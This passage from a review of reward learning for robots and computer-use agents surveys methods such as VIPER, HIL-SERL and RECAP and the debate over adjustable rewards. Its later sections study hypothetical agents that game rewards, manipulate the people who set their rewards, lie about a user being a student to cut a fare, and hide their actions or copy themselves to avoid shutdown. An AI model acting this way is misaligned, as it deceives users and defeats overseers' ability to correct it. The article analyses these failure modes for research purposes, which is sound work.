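where p is the probability the video model gives to the next frame after the recent ones, and eₜ is a bonus for exploring, with weight β. A frame with a probability of 0.5 earns −0.7 before the bonus, and one with a probability of 0.01 earns −4.6. The model stays fixed while the agent practises, which makes training more stable than with a discriminator.

The agents' behaviour collapsed without the bonus, which is necessary because the most likely sequence can be unlike any real one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, although a typical sequence has about 600.

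The researchers tested VIPER on 28 simulated tasks: 15 in movement control, seven Atari games and six with a robot arm. Without any reward from the tasks, it came close to expert performance on movement control. On the arm tasks, it did better than an agent trained on the true reward, which came only after a long sequence of correct actions.

But the expert videos of movement and games came from agents that the researchers had already trained on the true rewards. For movement control, they kept the best 50 of 1,000 attempts at each task. The experiment therefore shows that video can contain the information in a reward, but making these videos required having the reward already.

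VIPER tends to err by rewarding predictable scenes. In the demonstrations, the robot arm started slowly, so neighbouring frames were nearly identical and the model assigned high probability to an arm that stayed still. Agents trained on this reward rarely moved. Escontrela and colleagues fixed this by using only every fourth frame. They warn that agents may also seek out predictable states when the environment or the demonstrator behaves randomly.

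Details irrelevant to the task can affect training here too. In the expert videos of the video game Pong used to train the model, the opponent's score was always zero. When the opponent won a point during the agent's training, the scoreboard showed a score that was not in those videos, and the agent's play became erratic. Masking the scoreboard made its play more stable.

### Learning from the order of frames

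A simpler idea is that later frames of a successful video are usually closer to the goal. Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, trained a network to give each frame s a score u(s), so that the probability of frame i being later than frame j is

e^u(sᵢ) / (e^u(sᵢ) + e^u(sⱼ))

If the first frame scores 2 and the second scores 0, the probability that the first frame is later is 88%. This method needs only the order of the frames, unlike the clock labels used for many robot reward models, which also depend on how far apart the frames are.

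A policy trained on this score alone can exploit it, because the network has learned only from successful videos. In a simple maze, it gave high scores to areas that no demonstrator had visited, and moving towards the highest scores didn't always lead to the exit. The researchers therefore added a discriminator:

r(s) = log q(s) + α·log[D(s) / (1 − D(s))]

Here q(s) = 1/(1 + e^−u(s)) rises with the score, D(s) is now the probability that the frame comes from a demonstration, and α sets the weight of that second part. With α = 1, a frame with a score of 2 gets a reward of about −0.1 if D is 0.5, but −2.3 if D is 0.1. The second reward is lower than that of a familiar frame from the start of the video.

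Yang and colleagues compared the combined reward with a discriminator alone on six tasks, using a real robot arm. The robot trained with the combined reward swept every object off a table, whereas the one trained with the discriminator alone left 60% of them. It also learned to open a drawer, draw, and push an object past an obstacle, none of which the discriminator-only robot learned. Even the hardest tasks took less than two hours of practice. But changes in the background could still cause discriminator errors, and each task needed its own reward.

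Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, went back to using the clock, but applied it to pairs of frames. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the network learns to predict

d = (v − u)/(T − 1)

In a 101-frame video, going from frame 10 to frame 30 has a value of 0.2, and going back has a value of −0.2. The robot's reward at each step is the value the network predicts for its last two frames. Training on reversed pairs of frames makes the network give negative rewards for moving away from the goal. Without the reversed pairs, its rewards for failed grasps were too high.

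Robots trained with TimeRewarder, using 100 videos per task, reached nearly perfect success on nine of ten simulated tasks. They also did better on nine tasks than robots trained with the simulator's hand-written reward. However, the simulator also gave them an extra reward each time they completed the task. When the researchers removed it, the robots made some progress but never succeeded in the same 200,000 steps. TimeRewarder made an existing success check much easier to learn from, but didn't replace it. As Zhang and colleagues note in their survey, a reward can improve a policy without representing progress faithfully.

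The method has trouble with back-and-forth movements. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that opens a drawer, puts something in and withdraws. Two of the stages look the same, so the network averages their distances to the end, a mistake that REMORA was designed to avoid. Wiping a table consists almost entirely of such movements. When the cloth is at the left edge, the first stroke can look much like the ninth if the crumbs are too small to show up on camera. Giving the network several earlier frames should help, but Liu and colleagues left that to future work.

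### Inferred rewards compared with copied actions

The best-supported advantage of an inferred reward is that it can transfer to a different body, although all the robots in the examples here were simulated. XIRL's experiment with a sweeping task shows this most directly. VIPER also trained one type of robot arm on a task using videos of only another type doing it, although it had videos of the first type doing other tasks. In a test of TimeRewarder on three tasks, 20 videos of people plus one of the robot worked much better than either source alone. Human videos alone gave low success rates, so some footage of the robot was still needed.

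Evidence that a robot can find a new route is weaker. XIRL's agents did sweep in their own ways, but only because their different shapes required it. GAIfO and VIPER reward resemblance to the videos, so a better route that no demonstrator took gets a low reward. *Rank2Reward* has the same problem, because the discriminator that keeps the robot out of areas where the ranking is unreliable also discourages useful shortcuts.

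None of these experiments clearly shows an agent doing a task better than its demonstrator. GAIfO can't be expected to produce such an agent, because once the agent's transitions match the demonstrator's, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything and all behaviour earns the same reward. In the RARM experiment, the robot's starting policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in fewer than one in ten attempts at passing an object from one hand to the other. After 30 practice attempts with RARM's reward, it succeeded in 14 of 30, but there is no sign that it outperformed the people it had imitated. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) describes one way to go further, which requires people to rank several imperfect demonstrations, in addition to the video itself, so that the reward function can extrapolate the trend from worse to better.

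Copying also usually takes less practice than inferring a reward. In *Videos are Sample-Efficient Supervisions*, Liu, Li and Zhao (2025) compared a copying method based on latent actions with methods that infer rewards and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Copying learned the most from limited practice on 24 of 28 simulated tasks. They explain that an agent with an inferred reward has to explore enough to learn both the reward and which situations lead to it. GAIfO outperformed copying in 2018, and the difference may be because the newer copying method keeps improving its guesses about the actions as it practises. The agent could perform the demonstrator's actions in all these tasks, so they don't test the case where an inferred reward should help most.

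### The missing work on computer use

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a computer-use agent on a reward inferred in any of these ways from unlabelled screen recordings. ExeVRM comes close, since it judges a task from video alone, but it learned from recordings paired with instructions and labels for success or failure. Most work on tutorials is aimed at recovering the clicks and key presses rather than a reward.

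One likely reason is that a computer-use agent has the same mouse and keyboard as the person in the recording, so the strongest argument for inferring a reward doesn't apply. The mistakes described above also seem likely on screens. Most of a web page stays still, so a reward like VIPER's could be higher for an agent that waits on the results page than for one that clicks "buy". A person comparing fares may also go back and forth between the same two pages, much as the cloth moves back and forth on the table.

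Even a perfect recording of a user's behaviour can leave the reward ambiguous. A user who chooses a nonstop flight to Boston that costs $70 more may value the eight hours it saves, or may have an employer who pays for the ticket. If the user pays for the next trip, the right flight could depend on which explanation is true.

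## Rewards from human correction and real consequences

When a recording doesn't make a traveller's reasons clear, an agent that is still learning can ask her. It can also let a person take over when it makes a mistake, or act and measure what happens.

### Choosing between two attempts

In preference learning, a person looks at two attempts and picks the better one, and a reward model learns to give the chosen attempt a higher score. Most systems use the Bradley-Terry formula, which *Rank2Reward* also applied to pairs of frames:

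P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) is the total reward the model gives attempt A. Training minimises −log P for the choices people made, as in Robometer's preference loss.

Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every $10 of cost, including the traveller's time at w dollars an hour. A nonstop flight that costs $70 more and saves eight hours then has a reward (8w − 70)/10 higher than the alternative. The predicted chance that she picks the nonstop is 35% if w is $8 and 73% if w is $10, so if she picks it, $10 becomes about twice as plausible relative to $8 as it was before. If she later turns down a nonstop that costs $150 more and saves the same eight hours, her time is probably worth between $9 and $19 an hour to her. The agent can also ask her the same question about a trip she pays for herself, which recordings of business trips would not cover.

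But a comparison shows only which attempt is better. Someone who picks the less bad of two wrong bookings hasn't said that both were unacceptable. Developers also usually pool many people's answers, which shows how much people value their time on average instead of how much this traveller does. And people can compare only what they see, as with the simulated hand that appeared to hold an object because the hand was between the object and the camera.

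### Taking over the controls

If every attempt fails, comparing them gives a robot little idea of how to succeed. A person who takes over in the middle of the task can show it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called HIL-SERL around such interventions. For each task, it works as follows:

1. A person steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. The researchers use them to train a success classifier, and add more examples if it makes mistakes.
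2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises, and the classifier gives it a reward only when the task is done.
4. The person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from.

The system stores demonstrations and corrections in one dataset, and the robot's own actions and the same corrections in another. Each training step draws equally from both, so the corrections have a large influence even though they make up little of the practice time.

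HIL-SERL doesn't treat a correction as the right answer. It learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s, by reducing the gap between Q(s, a) and

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A correction gets a high value only if it leads towards a success. If the person's correction was slow or clumsy, the robot can find a better one.

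The researchers compared HIL-SERL with an imitation method, HG-DAgger, that copies the corrections directly. Both had the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of interventions. The table shows some of the results, with 100 trials for each task:

| Task | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
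| Clip a cable in place | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit a car dashboard | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

On average across all the tasks, imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time and HIL-SERL 100%. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, and the timing belt task took six. A perfect score in 100 trials doesn't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3%, but the result is far better than most for robots trained on real hardware.

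The corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the robot never fitted the dashboard and inserted the memory card in 48% of trials. It learned to flip an object in a pan perfectly without corrections. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed at all three tasks.

Corrections can also mislead the robot. The researchers advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the robot then overestimates the value of the situations that preceded the takeover. For example, if a person always straightens a tilted memory card and inserts it, the robot learns to treat tilting the card as a step towards success.

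HIL-SERL needs a new classifier for each task, and Luo's team didn't test it in unstructured environments such as homes. All or nearly all of its tasks also have a clear end that cameras can see. Later work mostly improves how robots use human corrections. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, starts with 20 demonstrations and combines practice with corrections. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises earlier systems for using reinforcement learning for the whole task instead of only the parts that need it.

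### RECAP and the human verdict

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence applied corrections to a much larger model. They started with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. They had trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many kinds of robot. Their method, RECAP, then improves the model through practice on one task at a time.

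After each attempt, a person labels it a success or a failure. Every step before the last gets a reward of −1. The last step gets 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. A second model, the value function, learns to predict the return, which is the sum of the remaining rewards, from any point in an attempt. For a successful attempt, the return is minus the number of steps left.

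RECAP uses these predictions to work out which actions helped. The advantage of an action is

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after N steps) − V(now)

where V is the predicted return. Suppose the value function predicts that 100 steps remain, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot gained 20 steps' worth of progress in ten. If the later prediction is 95, the advantage is −5.

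The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with an extra line of text marking each action's advantage as positive or negative. When the robot works, that line is always set to "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that went with good results. Corrections get the positive label whatever their estimated advantage, on the assumption that experts always correct well. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, keeps this rule.

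Compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone, practice more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Final success rates were above 90% on every main task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. A separate test required the collar of a T-shirt to face up after folding, and began from a position where the earlier policy often failed. Two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections, raised the success rate on this test to 97%.

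Amin's team found corrections most useful for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it hadn't tried. Interrupting a robot to correct it is disruptive, and even experts do it inconsistently. They also can't easily use corrections to teach a robot to work a little faster. Practice with a reward can teach it to speed up, because the robot loses a point for every step it takes.

People still did most of the judging, however. RECAP makes good use of a person's verdict on an attempt by spreading it over thousands of movements, but it still needs that verdict. Assembling cardboard boxes took two rounds of 960 attempts each, 360 of them with interventions, and people had to label the outcome of every attempt and reset the scene. For the published success rates, raters scored each attempt on several aspects of quality, and the researchers combined these scores into one verdict.

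### Counting the steps that remain

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, tried to remove that person from most of the training. They trained a model on demonstrations to do two things: predict the demonstrator's next action, and predict how many steps remained until the goal. If d(o, g) is the predicted number of steps from observation o to goal g, the reward for one step is

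r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

When the predicted number of remaining steps falls from 40 to 37, the robot earns a reward of 3. If it drops a peg and the prediction rises from 10 steps to 60, the robot loses 50. When the prediction falls below a small threshold, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it.

This is similar to the clock labels used for video reward models, since both come from the time in a successful recording. But the model predicts from the current scene, and a peg lying on the table usually means that many steps remain. In one recording, a socket began to slip from the gripper, and the slip was barely visible in only one wrist camera. The model immediately began to predict a wide range of finishing times.

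The researchers froze one copy of the model to provide the reward and trained another as the policy. On real robot arms that pushed blocks around a table, success rose from about 63% to 87–88% after roughly 20 hours of practice. The number of practice attempts was only about 3% of the number in the full demonstration dataset for this kind of task. One person supervised three or four robots and had to reset a station only when a block fell off or the blocks hadn't been shuffled for five minutes.

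The team then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which the demonstrations hadn't included. In about eight hours, two robots improved from 63% to 85%. They learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips so that it didn't spin. This is some of the best evidence that a learned reward can teach a skill nobody demonstrated, although pushing a banana is similar to pushing a block.

The reward can also lead to a better route than the demonstrator's. In a toy navigation task, the demonstrations passed through five unnecessary waypoints on the way to the target. The policy trained to copy them took similar detours, but practice with the steps-to-go reward made the route nearly direct.

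The method still depends on what the cameras can see. In one simulated task, a peg had to reach the far end of a socket, but no camera showed whether it had, so the researchers added a bonus from the simulator for real success. A robot loading a real dishwasher has the same problem, with no simulator to check for success. If every demonstration ends with a closed door, a robot that shuts the door on an empty rack produces an image that looks very close to finished.

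### Letting the world judge

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should rely much less on people's verdicts. They say most human feedback is prejudgement, given before anyone sees the consequences of the agent's action. For example, an expert might judge a proposed cake recipe without baking it. If somebody eats the cake and reports how it tasted, the reward reflects a consequence of what the agent did. Silver and Sutton call such rewards grounded, and they also count measurements such as exam results, costs, energy use and heart rate as grounded rewards.

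They object to imitation because copying a person doesn't test whether that person was right. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might attribute physical events to spirits, and more data from the same period wouldn't correct it. Without feedback from the world, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". For example, tutorial presenters leave the marketing box ticked. An agent couldn't tell from the recordings that this is a mistake, but it could from the unwanted emails that arrive later.

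A single measurement makes a poor goal, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network would take in the user's request and the agent's experience, then choose and combine the measurements that matter. In its simplest form, the reward would be

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a measurement and the weights w depend on the request. For "improve my fitness", the network might give weight to heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The agent learns to raise r, while the user's occasional reports of satisfaction adjust the weights. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of practice.

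For the flight, real consequences would reveal some errors that a screenshot doesn't. An airline won't let the traveller board with a confirmation page from an old booking. If the agent overwrote the noon meeting in her calendar, she won't get a reminder and will probably complain. But this evidence arrives weeks after the clicks that caused it, and one person takes too few trips for the agent to learn much by trial and error. Whether the agent found the cheapest fare is even harder to judge, because no later event reveals what would have happened with another ticket. If the traveller doesn't know that she overpaid by $40, she may report that she is delighted.

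Feedback comes sooner in the kitchen, where someone opens the dishwasher the next morning and finds the hand-painted cup ruined. This feedback is reliable, but the robot may have to ruin several cups before it can tell which ones to wash by hand.

### Byrnes's reply

Silver and Sutton present the adjustable reward as a safety benefit. If an agent pursued a bad goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, people could show concern and the reward would change before the agent did much harm. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set one another, and admit that adjusting the reward doesn't guarantee success. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

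Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that future AI may learn mainly from experience but thinks the proposal would fail. In the fitness example, an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or increase sleep by drugging the user. Adjusting the network's weights doesn't help if every reward it can produce has a dangerous best solution, so the proposal only moves the problem of choosing a reward into the network. Byrnes adds in *Foom & Doom 2* that designers must write reward functions in code, which makes it hard to express a wish that is easy to put in words.

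Silver and Sutton propose correcting the reward over time. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop: train the agent, see what it does, switch it off if necessary, change the reward and try again. This works for a boat that circles a lagoon, but an agent that plans well enough would treat being switched off as an obstacle and might hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it. It could also take actions, such as copying itself to another computer, that would make a later change to the reward useless.

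This argument is about future agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Today's language models get many of their tendencies from human text, and Byrnes wrote in the comments on the essay that ordinary debugging should keep working for now. The robots described above are also far from able to outwit their operators.

The flight example supports part of each position. If the agent books the wrong day, the traveller notices and the correction works as Silver and Sutton expect. If it gets a lower fare by falsely claiming that she is a student, she sees a good price and reports being satisfied. Her feedback then adjusts the reward in favour of false claims. This happens because satisfaction is also a proxy, and the user can correct only what she finds out about. It can happen even if the agent isn't scheming against anyone.

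### An agent that influences its own reward

An agent can persuade or mislead a person who is able to change its reward, or choose a convenient moment to ask them for feedback. If it learns its reward while trying to maximise it, it therefore has an incentive to steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would prevent this.

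Let h be the history of everything the agent did and observed, and P(R | h) the probability that the learning process gives to reward function R after that history. The process is unriggable if the average reward function it arrives at,

Σ P(h | π) P(R | h) R

summed over all histories and reward functions, is the same for every policy π, and stays the same for every policy from any later point onward. The agent can't push the result in a direction it prefers, at least on average.

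A stricter property is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where μ runs over the environments the agent might be in. The right reward is then a fact about the world. The agent's actions can uncover that fact but can't alter it.

In Armstrong's example, a child can ask either parent which career to pursue and will adopt the answer as its goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to do well in. If both parents are sure to agree, the child learns its goal by asking but can't influence it. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. A child that maximises reward will then ask the mother, even if it loses 1 point under either goal by doing so, because the remaining 9 points are still more than the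 1 it would get by asking the father.

The flight agent could face the same choice between a traveller who wants a nonstop flight and an employer who wants the lowest fare. If the employer's wish is easier to fulfil, the agent can get more reward by asking the employer. It could also ask the traveller for a rating before she notices that her itinerary has two connections.

A process can be unriggable and still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it gets the reward if its side loses. Either way, the final reward has a one-half chance of favouring white, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

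Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid world based on the career example. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent's model of the world already included this. As long as the agent didn't ask, the learning process stayed evenly split between the banker and doctor goals. The agent learned to avoid both parents and go straight to the banker's money. This earned 4.9 under the learning process's reward but −0.1 under the doctor's reward, where 0.9 was possible.

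Their remedy is to base the reward on what people would have said if the agent hadn't acted. For example, the goal could be whatever the user would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still forge a note, but the forgery isn't evidence of what the user would have written. But somebody has to define this imaginary case precisely in advance. Armstrong's team concludes that a process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward is such a process, so a capable agent can manipulate the same feature that lets users correct the reward.

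Ghasemipour's frozen reward model avoids this, because nothing the robot does during practice can change it. But nobody can correct it during practice either, so if it gives full reward for a closed door and an empty rack, it will keep doing so until someone stops the training.

### Imitation first, reward afterwards

HIL-SERL, RECAP and Ghasemipour's system all start with demonstrations and add a reward later. Ghasemipour's team borrowed this order from language model training, where models usually learn from good examples before reinforcement learning. The computer-use agents in CUA-GYM were trained in the same two stages.

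The sequence removes much of the exploration problem that held back the early web agents. If imitation raises an agent's success rate to 30%, a batch of 16 attempts contains at least one success more than 99% of the time. A plain reward for success is then often enough, so designers can omit many of the hand-written bonuses for partial progress that caused trouble in the Lego task.

Practice also makes up for some of the limits of imitation. The robots became faster than their imitation-trained versions and learned to recover from their own mistakes, including some the demonstrators never made.

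But the sequence doesn't reliably show which attempts succeeded. RECAP still relied on people to decide that, and the other two systems used models that can assess only what the cameras show. As an agent improves, practice can take it further from the demonstrations, and its behaviour depends more on how its attempts are judged. For example, tutorials can teach an agent to reach the payment page, but a reward that accepts any ticket on the right date will also accept one bought with the employer's card.
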